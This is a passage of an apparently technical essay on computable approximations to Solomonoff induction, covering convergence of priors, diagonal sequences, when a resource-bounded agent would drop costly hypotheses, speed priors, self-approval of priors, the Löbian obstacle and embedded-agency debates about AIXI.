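Two predictors with different gaps may disagree, and Neth asks whether more data would bring them together. For Solomonoff priors built on different universal machines, it does. The reason is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two priors both give every finite string a positive probability, and whatever has positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. Then, with probability 1 according to the first prior, the two will come to agree about everything still to be observed. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition in both directions, because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach use this to argue that the choice of machine does not matter much in the end. ("With probability 1" leaves exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these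 priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.)

Defenders also answer the complaint that M is uncomputable by proposing a computable approximation. Neth's dilemma is that they cannot give both answers. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, and then the theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives an event positive probability and another gives it zero, the first gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data. So a defender can either keep the guarantee of agreement, which holds for priors that no agent can use, or use an approximation and lose the guarantee.

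His example pairs a predictor that treats all data as coin flips with one that assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0. The coin-flip predictor's diagonal sequence is all zeros, because 0 and 1 are always equally likely under it and ties go to 0. On that sequence, the first predictor gives each next bit probability 1/2 and the second gives it probability 1. The convergence theorem requires both priors to give every finite string a positive probability, but the second predictor gives probability zero to any string that contains a 1. The example therefore breaks two of the theorem's conditions, and a critic could attribute the disagreement to the wrong one.

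An easy repair is to have the second predictor put weight 1/2 on "zeros for ever" and 1/2 on coin flips, which gives every finite string a positive probability. After ten zeros, it gives another zero a probability of about 0.9995, and this rises with each further zero, while the coin-flip predictor stays at 1/2. If a 1 ever arrives, the second predictor's weight on "zeros for ever" falls to 0 and the two predictors agree from then on. The probability that this happens is 1 under the coin-flip predictor but only 1/2 under the mixed one.

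Neth's argument does not depend on counting a coin-flip predictor as an approximation of M, which a defender might reject because such a predictor never learns anything. Neth assumes only that an approximation is a computable probability measure. Sterkenburg observes that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of some Solomonoff prior, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits. The dilemma also arises under a stricter standard. For example, two agents might use the same natural universal machine and the same kind of cutoff, but one might have enough extra computing time to include the program for the other's diagonal sequence. On that sequence, the agent with more time soon predicts every bit with near certainty, while the other sees the same data but never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

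Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on which events have probability zero. They would then converge, but only because they all excluded the same computable sequences from the start, and M was appealing because it excluded no computable sequences.

Neth also discusses a referee's reply that an agent might have M as its real prior and use the approximation only as a tool for working out what M implies, much as someone can calculate with 3.14 without believing that π is 3.14. Neth grants that this would remove the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. His doubt seems right where lock-out is concerned, because an agent gains nothing from a hypothesis that no later data could make it act on, whichever prior we call its real one.

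### How rare are the excluded sequences?

A natural objection is that the argument concerns a contrived case, a sequence built to defeat the predictor. Carnap replied to Putnam along these lines. Putnam had used the example of a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He would admit only laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so a formula meant to capture those methods should be able to do so too.

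The strength of the reply depends on what "rare" means. Diagonal sequences are rare among coin-flip sequences, but so are all computable sequences, which together have probability zero. M is a fairer standard. If the recipe is 5,000 bits long, its weight in M is 2^−5000, and a designer who trusts M can ignore the diagonal sequence unless some much shorter program prints it. The reply works for that sequence, but not for everything else that a time limit excludes. The program Slow in the earlier table was only 10 bits long, so its weight in M was about one in a thousand.

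Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps. After n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with the first that fits. It fails only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see how anything in nature would produce one. But this predictor needs about 2^62 steps after 30 bits, which would take 146 years at a billion steps a second. For an agent with an ordinary computing budget, the diagonal sequence takes about as much computation to produce as the agent's own predictions, so a world that can run the agent can probably produce the sequence too.

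Legg also reports that Vladimir V'yugin found an efficient procedure that uses random bits and, with high probability, produces sequences that computable forecasting systems cannot predict. So whether unpredictable data is rare depends on where the data comes from.

An agent's diagonal sequence could come from another agent that has a reason to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an agent wants to match, and always shows the side that its predictor rates as more probable for its rival. If the rival has a copy of the agent's program, the same record of past rounds and about as much computing time, it can work out what the agent will show and then show the opposite, so the agent loses every round. The agent could instead toss its coin, which would win half the rounds on average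 whatever the rival did. But it would never learn to do better, although an observer with more computing time could predict the rival perfectly. The rival constructs the agent's diagonal sequence because doing so wins the game, so the sequence's rarity under M does not indicate how often the agent will meet it.

Copies of the agent raise a similar difficulty even when they are not trying to defeat it. Suppose two copies work in the same building and each has to predict what the other will do. Each could try to run the other's program, but that program needs as much computation as the agent itself, which puts it over the agent's limit unless the agent has some special way of representing itself. A hypothesis that needs little computation is often enough, for example when the other copy follows the same routine every morning. But when the other copy's choice depends on a long calculation with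 no shortcut, the agent can only use rough regularities to predict it. Faster hardware does not help if both copies receive it and use it to calculate for longer.

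## When would an agent choose to drop hypotheses that are expensive to run?

Every agent that has to finish its calculations leaves out some computable hypotheses, but the diagonal argument does not determine which ones, or whether they are left out temporarily or permanently. An agent can influence both if computing uses up resources it values and it can rewrite its own program. Such an agent leaves out a hypothesis when the expected benefit of running it is worth less than the resources required.

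The parts of this argument come from decision theory and from work on speed priors, but no paper, LessWrong thread or Alignment Forum thread seems to combine them to conclude that an agent might choose to lock out hypotheses. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks a related question, whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent we might build, but it does not list lock-out among its problems. The argument below and most of the replies to it are therefore reconstructions.

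### What a run is worth

Suppose an agent has a decision to make and a long record of past observations. Before deciding, it could run a heavy hypothesis h, which takes t steps at a cost of c per step. If h fails to reproduce the record, the agent discards it and has lost only the cost of the run. If h does reproduce the record, the agent has strong evidence for it and can act on its next prediction. Let w be the probability, before the run, that h is true. Let s be the stake, which is what the agent loses by acting without h when h is true. The run gains s with probability w, while the agent pays for it in any case, so it should keep h if

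w × s > c × t.

A 20-bit hypothesis with weight 2^−20 has a weight of about one in a million. If the stake is $1,000 and the price is $10^−9 per step, or a dollar per billion steps, the weight times the stake is just under a tenth of a cent, which buys about 950,000 steps. At a billion steps a second, the agent should run the hypothesis for roughly a millisecond.

New data generally doesn't improve the odds of h unless someone runs it. Suppose the record is 60 bits long and looks like coin flips, and the agent has no idea what h would print. The coin-flip hypothesis gave this record probability 2^−60. As far as the agent knows, h is equally likely to print any of the 2^60 strings of that length, so h also gets 2^−60, and the odds between the two don't change. If the agent then runs h and it prints exactly the record, its odds relative to coin flips rise from 2^−20 to 2^40. If a hypothesis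 that takes little compute has predicted the record well, the odds of the untested h relative to it fall. So a hypothesis that fails the test today will probably fail it next year too, even if it would have predicted every observation in between, unless the stake or the compute needed to run it changes.

With w = 2^−l for a program of l bits, taking logarithms turns the test into

l + log₂ t < log₂(s/c).

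In the example, the right-hand side is about 39.9, and the left-hand side is the phase in which the schedule FAST first completes the program. An agent that uses Solomonoff's weights and pays for its time would therefore keep the hypotheses that FAST completes by about phase 40 and drop the rest. Doubling the stake or halving the price adds one phase. At these prices, a program of 40 bits or more is not worth running for even one step, at least when the agent considers it by itself. An agent that spends the full w × s on every hypothesis spends at most s in total, because the weights add up to no more than 1.

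The test can also reject a hypothesis that the agent thinks almost certain. No weight exceeds 1, so with these figures no hypothesis is worth more than 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes. Slow, from the earlier table, needed 2^40 steps to print the data, and it had 99.9 per cent of the weight under M among the three programs that fit. Even if an oracle supplied that figure, running Slow would be worth 999 dollars to the agent and would cost 1,100. The agent would therefore drop Slow on this occasion, without having made any error about what is true.

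### Which stake, and over what period?

An agent that expects to make many decisions should count a hypothesis's value over all of them when deciding whether to test it. Suppose the agent will face 10,000 decisions, each with 1,000 dollars at stake, and that one run over the record is enough to establish whether h fits. The total stake is ten million dollars, so the same 20-bit hypothesis is worth about 9.50 dollars, which pays for 9.5 billion steps. An agent with a long future can therefore afford to test many hypotheses once, even if testing them before each decision would be too expensive. If h passes, the agent still has to pay for each new prediction, but w is then close to 1, so the limit for each decision is about 10^12 steps.

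Running h once is less useful when h has so far agreed with a hypothesis that takes little compute but will later diverge from it. Both reproduce the past observations, so the run doesn't change their relative odds. The agent would need to run h again before each decision to check whether the two still agree, and the expected benefit would have to justify that computation while h has only its original weight of one in a million.

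The stake also depends on which other hypotheses the agent keeps. Suppose two heavy programs always make the same predictions. While both are on the list, each has a stake of zero, because the agent loses nothing by dropping one if it keeps the other. If it calculates both stakes from the current list and then drops both programs, it loses their predictions altogether. It should drop one and recalculate the other's stake before deciding whether to drop that too.

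Testing programs one at a time can go wrong in another way when they share most of their work. For example, a thousand 20-bit hypotheses might all begin with the same ten-million-step simulation of an ocean and differ only in a few quick steps at the end. Each is worth about a tenth of a cent and costs a cent to run, so an agent that considers them one at a time drops all thousand. As a group, they are worth 95 cents and cost little more than one cent, because the agent needs to run the simulation only once. The agent should therefore apply the inequality to sets of hypotheses, since applying it to each program separately will make it drop more than it should by its own standards.

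Finally, if the agent has a fixed number of steps before a deadline, c is whatever it could have gained by using a step for something else. An agent with many promising hypotheses and little time has a high c even if its electricity is free.

### Paying for time twice

So far the weight has not depended on running time. Under the speed prior S_Kt it does, and the 20-bit hypothesis has the weight 2^−20/t. The test becomes

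2^−20 × s / t > c × t,

so t² has to be less than about 950,000, and the limit falls to about 980 steps. Time counts against h once in the prior and again in the bill. Schmidhuber's own prior, which also counts length twice, leaves h with about one step.

| Weight of the 20-bit hypothesis | Limit in steps | With a stake 1,000 times higher | With steps a million times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 (M) | 950,000 | 950 million | 950 billion |
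| 2^−20/t (S_Kt) | 980 | 31,000 | 980,000 |
| 2^−40/t (S_Fast) | about 1 | 30 | 950 |

The last two columns matter more for lock-out than the first. Under M, the limit grows in proportion to the stake and to the number of steps a dollar buys. Under the speed priors, it grows only with the square root of their product, so an agent that waits for cheaper computing waits much longer. These figures use the raw weight as the agent's probability, which is roughly right when quick hypotheses hold most of the total weight. If every surviving hypothesis is slow, the penalties largely cancel when the agent rescales its weights.

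Whether it is wrong to count time twice depends on why the prior penalises time. Schmidhuber's reason is that whoever computes our universe has limited resources. If he is right, data that takes long to compute is less likely to occur. The agent's own computing time is a separate consideration, so an agent that shares his view should count both. A designer might instead choose S_Kt only because slow programs are inconvenient to run. In that case the prior already includes a penalty for the agent's computing time, and the agent then subtracts it a second time. The agent could not detect the duplication from its own calculations, because for this agent 2^−20/t is the probability that h is true.

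### Three routes to lock-out

An agent that doesn't run h today may still reconsider tomorrow. It locks h out only if it loses the means or the motive to reconsider, which can happen in at least three ways.

If a hard cutoff has already given h zero weight, w × s is zero for every stake, so any saving in computation is enough reason to delete h. The agent would also have reason to delete the code that lets it raise the cutoff later. It is certain that every hypothesis beyond the cutoff is false, so it expects a higher cutoff only to use more computation. *Open Problems* gives an example in which the form of a prior produces the zero. Dai imagines a version of Solomonoff's method that uses a richer logical language in place of programs, and an alien who claims to own a device that decides the truth of any statement in that language. The language has no finite description of such a device,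 so the method gives the alien's claim probability zero, though a person would give it a small positive probability. An agent that relied on this method would pay nothing to try the device.

The answer depends largely on whether the agent uses the zero probability it assigns to expensive hypotheses when making decisions about its own program. Its designer may have meant the cutoff only to produce predictions on time, and may have given the agent a separate, rougher estimate for those decisions. If that estimate leaves some probability that one of the programs the agent never runs is true, deleting them no longer looks harmless to the agent.

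In other cases the weight is positive, but the expected gain is too small. Running a 20-bit hypothesis that needs ten million steps has an expected gain of a tenth of a cent and costs a whole cent. The agent is right not to run it at these prices, and it knows it would do so if the stake rose, or the price of computation fell, by a little over tenfold. Lock-out follows only if the agent also removes h from everything its successor could ever run, and it needs a further reason to do that.

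The last way an agent could come to drop hypotheses that need a lot of computation is by making an irreversible rewrite too early. In the example of Slow, Medium and Long, suppose that the agent uses FAST to approximate M. After phase 38, it has found Medium and Long and gives Medium 99.9 per cent of the weight. It might reasonably conclude that a small successor that runs only Medium would predict almost as well with a tiny fraction of the computation. If it had continued to phase 50, three and a half years later, it would have given Slow 99.9 per cent. Slow never had a low weight under M itself. The agent acted on an unfinished estimate of M, and its successor can't finish the calculation.

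A careful agent could notice the danger. Besides its running total, it has a list of programs that are still running and have not yet contradicted the data. Slow is on that list with a weight of 2^−10, a thousand times that of Medium. But many programs on the list will never print another bit, and the agent cannot tell which. It knows only that the missing weight is between zero and the total weight of the list. That range is too wide for the agent to tell whether a rewrite is safe.

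The existence of good approximations does not help much. A commenter in *failures of an embodied aixi*, a LessWrong discussion about placing AIXI inside the world it predicts, accepts that no agent can perfectly model the universe from within it, but maintains that Solomonoff induction can still yield a good computable approximation. Even if so, an irreversible rewrite happens at a particular time, so what matters is how good the approximation is by then. Neth's result adds to the difficulty, because two agents that start with the same ideal and rewrite themselves around different approximations may never agree, whatever they observe afterwards.

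### Postponing instead of deleting

An obvious reply is that the agent could store the code for h without running it. This would save almost as many resources as deleting h, because storing the code takes very few resources compared with running it.

An agent does not need to store a short program such as a 20-bit one, because it can produce every 20-bit string by counting to about a million. Its successor would lose h permanently only if it lacked a routine that runs arbitrary programs or could not change its limit. Such a routine might take a few thousand bits. In the simple case with a common stake, the agent can store the single number log₂(s/c) and resume FAST where it stopped when that number rises, so it does not have to check each postponed hypothesis to see whether it has become worthwhile.

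The comparison with deletion is then easy to write down. Let r be the probability that h will become cheap enough to run while the stake still matters, and let k be the cost of keeping the option open. Postponing beats deleting if

w × s × r > k,

where the later cost of running h is small enough to ignore. In the example w × s is about a tenth of a cent. If the option costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, r has to be only about one in a thousand. An agent that expects computers to improve would easily pass this test, so the price of computing gives it a good reason to leave h alone for now and hardly any reason to destroy the means of running it.

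This reply answers the case where the gain is too small. It doesn't help a hypothesis with zero weight, because w × s × r is still zero and any positive k exceeds it. In the case of the premature rewrite, it helps only if the agent uses the list of unfinished programs when it estimates w × s × r. If the agent uses only its current total, Slow has zero weight and keeping the option seems wasteful.

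Keeping the option to test h later sometimes takes a lot of storage, because the agent needs its record of past observations. A million one-bit observations take up 125 kilobytes, but a camera that delivers a million bits a second fills about four terabytes in a year, and an agent might well choose to keep a summary instead. Losing the full record would delay h's recovery but not prevent it. The successor can still run h from its beginning, computing through the years whose observations were discarded, and score it only on new observations. If h predicts each new bit correctly while its rivals guess, it makes up 20 bits in 20 observations.

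An agent that gives h a positive weight might still remove the routine that runs arbitrary programs. Memory can be so scarce that saving a few thousand bits matters, as on a small sensor that runs for years on one battery. The routine is also a security risk, because an intruder could use it for other purposes. These reasons have little to do with the running time of h, and removing the routine would drop fast hypotheses as well as slow ones.

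All this assumes that the agent counts its successor's computing steps as its own. If it is penalized only for the steps it takes itself, it can build a successor with no limits on computation and let the successor run the hypotheses that need many steps. Dropping those hypotheses would then not reduce the agent's penalty, so it would have no motive to do so.

### Faster hardware and outside computers

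The probability r depends on what the agent believes about future computers. An idea of Bill Hibbard's suggests that an agent with room only for light hypotheses could have sensible beliefs about the value of heavy ones. In a January 2015 message in *self modeling and motivated value selection*, Benja Fallenstein explains the idea in her own terms, as a use for a version of AIXI with limited resources. Suppose the agent's average score has risen significantly every time it upgraded its hardware. A model of the environment far too small to simulate the real world could still capture this relationship and predict a better score after the next upgrade.

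An agent can have some reason to keep heavy hypotheses even when it gives them all zero weight. The cutoff excludes heavy programs, but it still allows a short, quick program which predicts that more computing will raise scores, as it has before. The agent would then estimate zero gain from heavy programs in one part of its calculation and a positive gain from running more of them in another. Its decision about the rewrite depends on which estimate it uses.

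But the agent can learn this pattern only if it exists. If the cutoff stays at 2^30 steps however fast the machine is, an upgrade produces the same predictions sooner, and any rise in the score comes only from speed. The agent would learn that faster hardware is useful but would have no evidence that a higher cutoff is. Past upgrades also provide little evidence about a hypothesis that the agent won't be able to run until ten upgrades from now.

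An agent can also benefit from a slow program without including it among its hypotheses. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, observes that a Bayesian is not supposed to change its prior, but that it could perhaps build external computing devices, and that the agent and device together might count as an extended agent with a different prior. Dai has in mind devices that could compute uncomputable functions, but an ordinary supercomputer is enough here. If it runs Slow and prints the next bit each time, the agent can use the rule "expect whatever the printout shows", which is short and fast enough to fit within its limits. If the rule takes 30 bits to write down, then after 40 correct forecasts it has about a thousand times the weight of coin-flipping. A commenter under *Open Problems* makes a similar point about aliens who may own a halting oracle. Trusting their answers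 about which programs halt is a computable strategy, so an agent using Solomonoff induction can learn that it works.

In the thread that Dai started, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that Solomonoff's sum already includes every computable way of reasoning about the universe, so M would gain only a limited advantage from an ordinary supercomputer. This reply does not apply to an agent with a cutoff, because its list of hypotheses leaves out any reasoner that runs for longer than the limit. The supercomputer may therefore provide information that the agent could not have worked out.

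An agent that gives Slow zero weight, and has no other reason to think that longer calculations help, will not rent a supercomputer to run it. The agent will benefit from the printout only if someone else has produced it for their own purposes and left it where the agent can see it. That may be quite common in a world with many agents, but the agent would be relying on luck.

### Stakes that grow with the world

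The figures so far assumed a stake of 1,000 dollars. Suppose instead that the agent cares about everybody who lives in the world that h describes, and that a program with a longer running time can describe a larger world. If the stake is a dollars for each step, then s = a × t, and t appears on both sides of the test. It cancels, leaving

w × a > c.

If the stake grows in proportion to running time, a 20-bit hypothesis is worth running however long it takes, provided the stake is more than about a tenth of a cent per step. If the stake grows faster than running time, the hypotheses that take the most computation are most worth running, and the agent's other concerns hardly affect what it does.

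In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return a benefit so large that even a tiny probability that he is honest seems to outweigh the money. Solomonoff's prior is vulnerable to such offers because a short program can specify a huge number. Replacing a million with a tower of a million exponents adds only a few bits to the program, so the prior weight falls slightly while the promised benefit grows enormously.

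An agent can act on such a hypothesis even if it could never finish running it. In his thread, Dai describes a person who believes that the next symbol will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where a correct guess pays BB(101). BB is the busy beaver function, which gives the greatest number of steps that a halting machine of a given size can take, and no program computes it for every size. Without working out either number, the person knows that BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the expected payoff is more than 1, and can decide to bet on 0. The keep-or-drop test does not protect an agent that reasons this way, because the hypothesis can influence its decisions even if the agent refuses to run it.

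A speed prior offers partial protection. If a program that runs for t steps has weight 2^−20/t and a stake of a × t, the expected stake is 2^−20 × a. This stays the same as the running time grows, while the cost of running the program rises. If a is one dollar, the program is worth running for at most about 950 steps. The protection works as long as the program has to compute each person in the world it describes, since it then needs at least one step per person. It fails if the agent's utility depends on a number that the program merely writes down, because a program can write a number with about t digits in t steps, and dividing a number that large by t barely reduces it.

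*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that if an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions and its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The result rests on assumptions that the paper describes as plausible, except perhaps for one. The toy machine can illustrate how a sum might fail. Suppose its codes 0, 10, 110 continue without end, so that there is one program of each length l, with weight 2^−l, and the program of length l leads to a utility of (−2)^l. Each weight times its utility is then −1 or +1 in turn, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, and the agent has no expected utility to maximise. If keeping h and dropping h both have undefined values, the agent cannot compare them.

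A hard cutoff fixes this in a sense, because a finite list of hypotheses always has a finite sum. An agent with an unbounded utility function might even value its cutoff for that reason. But in the toy example, the sum is 0 if the agent stops after an even number of programs and −1 if it stops after an odd number. The agent can't use the full sum to decide where to stop, because that sum is undefined, and if it uses the truncated sum, it will favor whichever cutoff it already has.

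The result changes if utility is bounded. Suppose the best and worst possible outcomes differ by 1,000 dollars' worth of utility. The stakes then can't exceed that amount, however many people h describes, while the cost of running h still rises with t. The earlier limit, l + log₂ t < 39.9, therefore applies to every hypothesis the agent considers individually. Dropping a group of hypotheses with a combined probability of one in a million lowers the agent's expected utility by at most a tenth of a cent, so the agent can bound the loss without running any of them. This estimate of the maximum loss is only as accurate as the agent's probabilities, and it is zero for hypotheses beyond a hard cutoff. Raising the bound on utility a thousandfold, to a million dollars' worth, raises the limit on l + log₂ t by only about ten bits.

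## Does the agent's approval of its own prior show that the prior is stable?

An agent uses its own prior to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the computation needed to run it. When it evaluates that prior as a whole, it must use the same prior, because it has no other probabilities with which to estimate how well a different one would do. A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent will then prefer the prior it already has. A computable approximation often fails to meet these conditions, and an agent with a very bad prior can meet them as easily as one with a good prior.

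### Why a Bayesian expects its own prior to do best

Suppose an agent with prior P considers switching to another prior, Q. Computation is free, and only the agent's predictions affect what happens to it. (The second condition would fail if a customer refused to deal with any forecaster whose code contained a certain hypothesis.) The agent expects each string x of n bits to occur with probability P(x), so the extra log loss it expects from the switch is

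D = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all strings x of n bits.

D is minus the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) under P. Statisticians call it the divergence of Q from P, and it is never negative. The average of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) under P is at most 1, because the P(x) cancel and leave a sum of Q(x). Since the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which is at most zero. D equals zero only if P and Q agree on every string.

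This works only if P's probabilities add up to 1. Because M's don't, an agent that used M without rescaling it would choose to change its prior. On the toy machine with three programs, rescaling raises the probability of the first 0 from 7/8 to 1, which saves 0.19 bits whenever the machine prints anything.

Let P assign 1 per cent to a program that prints only ones and 99 per cent to a fair coin, and let Q be the coin alone. Ten ones in a row have a probability of about 1.1 per cent under P and 0.1 per cent under Q, so P's loss on that string is 3.49 bits lower than Q's. On each of the other 1,023 strings, P's loss is 0.0145 bits higher, because P assigns 1 per cent to a program that turned out wrong. When these differences are weighted by P's probabilities, dropping the program raises the expected loss by 0.024 bits.

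| Observations | Expected cost of dropping the program, according to P | Expected cost of restoring it, according to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 100 | 0.92 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.9 bits | 0.014 bits |

None of these figures depends on what the program prints. The coin is equally likely to produce any ten-bit string, so the agent can work out, without running a slow program, how much it would lose by dropping it.

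Suppose that computation costs money and that each bit of log loss costs the agent a dollar. If the agent expects to spend more than 2.4 cents on running the program over ten observations, Q has the lower expected total cost, even when the expectation is calculated with P. Over a hundred observations the program is worth 92 cents, so an agent that would drop it for a short job might keep it for a long one. The proof of self-approval is still correct, but it covers only prediction loss and leaves out the cost of computation.

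The last column of the table shows why the switch is hard to undo. Once the agent has become Q, it is certain of the coin hypothesis and expects to lose money by returning to P, even if computing has since become free. P would sell the program for 2.4 cents, and Q would have to be paid about a cent to take it back.

### What the approval is worth as evidence

Removing a hypothesis that a hard cutoff has already given zero weight leaves P unchanged, so D is zero. The calculation uses only P, so the agent gets this result in every environment. Suppose one copy of the agent is in a world generated by a fast program, and another is in a world that only a slow program beyond the cutoff generates. The second copy may lose one bit on every observation for years, while its coin-flip hypothesis accounts for the losses as noise. Both copies still approve of their prior at each review. Evidence favours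 one possibility over another only if it is more probable under the first. Approval is certain in both worlds, so it is no evidence that the prior is right.

Agents without a cutoff approve of themselves just as reliably. Suppose one agent gives 1 per cent to "all ones", another gives 1 per cent to "all zeros", and both give the rest to a fair coin. Over ten observations, each expects to lose 0.035 bits by adopting the other's prior, so both refuse to swap. The second agent's calculation is correct, but if the next ten bits are all ones, it will have lost 3.5 bits by refusing.

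In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) draws a distinction that applies here, between an agent's consistency with itself and external standards of performance. Conditions such as Bayes optimality concern self-consistency, and Wyeth doubts that they are optimality conditions at all. Wyeth suspects that people ultimately want an optimal method to do at least as well as other methods on actual data.

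An agent can fall short of the external standard forever even if its prior gives the truth positive weight. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe environments in which one wrong action causes a permanent loss. For instance, an agent might think there is a 10 per cent chance of a pit behind a door, and consider the pit bad enough to leave the door shut. It then never makes the observation that would change its estimate. Its policy is optimal by its own estimates, but it may keep missing whatever is actually behind the door.

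### Estimates that change without new data

A true Bayesian can also trust the opinions it will hold later. In the example above, the first bit is a 1 with probability 50.5 per cent. A 1 would raise the share of "all ones" from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, and a 0 would reduce it to zero. The probability-weighted average of the two results is still 1 per cent. The agent can't expect its opinion to drift in any particular direction, so it has no reason to constrain its future self.

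An approximation that continues to compute between observations can break this rule. Whether an agent using one approves of a rewrite depends on when it evaluates the rewrite. In the earlier example, an agent running the schedule FAST moved almost all its weight from Medium to Slow between phases 38 and 50 without receiving a new bit. After phase 38 it would have estimated that it would lose nothing by dropping Slow, but after phase 50 it would have considered Slow the only program it had to keep.

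Somebody with a faster computer could make money from this. In the earlier case, the data so far is 00 and the program Pairs needs a year for each bit. The agent at first gives another 0 a probability of 1 and will pay a dollar for a ticket that returns a dollar if the next bit is 0. Two years later, before the next bit arrives, its estimate has fallen to 4/5 and it will sell the ticket back for 80 cents. It has then lost 20 cents, whatever the next bit is. This resembles the Dutch books that philosophers use against incoherent beliefs, except that the other party had to know something the agent had not yet computed.

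The agent could protect itself by anticipating its own later estimate. If it thought there was an even chance that Pairs would print 00, the average of its possible later estimates would be 0.9, and it would pay 90 cents for the ticket. To do this, it needs probabilities for what unfinished programs will print, which FAST does not supply. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. A longer run would show what Pairs prints, but the agent needs the probabilities before that run.

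D may be hard to calculate even when P is fixed, coherent and computable. There are about 10^18 strings of 60 bits, so summing over all of them would take 36 years at a billion strings a second. The agent could instead average over a few thousand strings drawn at random from P, which works well for a finished prior. With a running estimate, however, the agent samples only from programs that have already printed the data, so it never sees a string that would show how much weight the unfinished programs should get.

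### Approving a successor by proof

An agent that distrusts estimates might accept a successor only if it can prove that the successor will do no harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013 and found a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

Let T be the formal theory in which the agent writes its proofs, for example arithmetic together with a description of its hardware. The agent makes a change only if T proves that the change is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule in the same theory. The agent can't check every change the successor might make, so it would like to argue generally that the successor will make only changes that T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The second claim requires T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for each relevant statement φ.

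Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory T of this strength can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that it can already prove. His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and so it proves φ. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", we can conclude φ. This reasoning works within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L. It also proves that it proves L, so it proves φ without the supposition. If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

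The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. After these three rewrites, the agent can't approve another successor this way. Its standard of proof weakens with each rewrite, so that standard is not reflectively stable.

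The obstacle may bias an agent's choice of prior toward a narrow successor, one that only runs a fixed list of quick programs. Such a successor does not have to prove anything, so the agent can verify it by inspecting its code. The agent would have to trust the reasoning of a successor that could later readmit slow programs after proving that this is safe, which makes that successor harder to approve by a strict standard of proof. This consequence seems to be unpublished, and it applies only to agents that insist on proof. An agent that would accept a 99 per cent probability that its successor reasons correctly does not need a proof in T that T is sound, though it does need a probabilistic model of the successor.

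### Can the agent model itself?

An exact model of the agent may require too much computation for the agent to consider. The diagonal argument implies this for a predictor with a cutoff, which needs far more steps to make one prediction than it allows any hypothesis. Whether a good approximate model could replace an exact one is disputed, mostly in the case of AIXI.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive the agent's actions as input, so none of them contains the process that chooses the actions. Critics conclude that AIXI, if someone could install it in a robot, would not understand that the robot's processor does its thinking. It would see no value in stopping cosmic rays from flipping bits in the memory that holds its predictor, because its plans all assume that AIXI will choose the later actions, whatever happens to the chips.

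AIXI's defenders point out that its hypotheses include detailed simulations of the room, the robot and the robot's circuits, with a computable approximation of AIXI running on the processor. These simulations would predict well and gain weight because the room really does contain such a robot. They would lack only an exact copy of AIXI, which no program can compute. Critics answer that the simulations take each action from outside, so a simulated laser could cut the robot in half and the next action would still appear on the simulated output wire.

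Another proposal lets AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on computation time and program length, write programs for the robot instead of choosing single movements. The robot runs each program and then reloads AIXItl from a backup. This lets AIXItl rewrite the machine it runs on, which the critics had said it could not do. However, it still would not know that the backup is itself, and it would have no control over what happens to the backup.

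The defenders' case is strongest for AIXI proper, whose hypotheses include every computable simulation. An agent with a cutoff has only cruder models of itself. These may well be enough for it to learn that hammers damage processors. But to decide whether to keep its prior, it needs to know how it would predict over the next million observations with and without a given hypothesis, which it often can't work out from a crude model.

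In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove theorems that settle part of this dispute. They study "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that its hypotheses have to explain the agent's actions as well as its observations. They consider a simple environment in which each reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never fully learns this rule, because at infinitely many steps the probability it gives to the correct reward is below some fixed number less than 1.

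This happens because no hypothesis on the list generates these actions. A program that encodes the copying rule must also predict the actions, and it loses weight when it gets them wrong. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1, the predictor learns this environment and every other deterministic one. They leave open whether the rescaling also helps with random environments. They also assume that an adversary picks the actions. In a working agent, the actions would come from joint AIXI's own policy, which might never produce the troublesome sequence, so the result doesn't fully support either the critics or the defenders.

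### A predictor inside its own hypothesis class

Solomonoff's predictor is not among its own hypotheses, because no program can compute its predictions. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) object that the environments the predictor considers therefore cannot contain another system as powerful as itself, and they propose fixing this with a reflective oracle.

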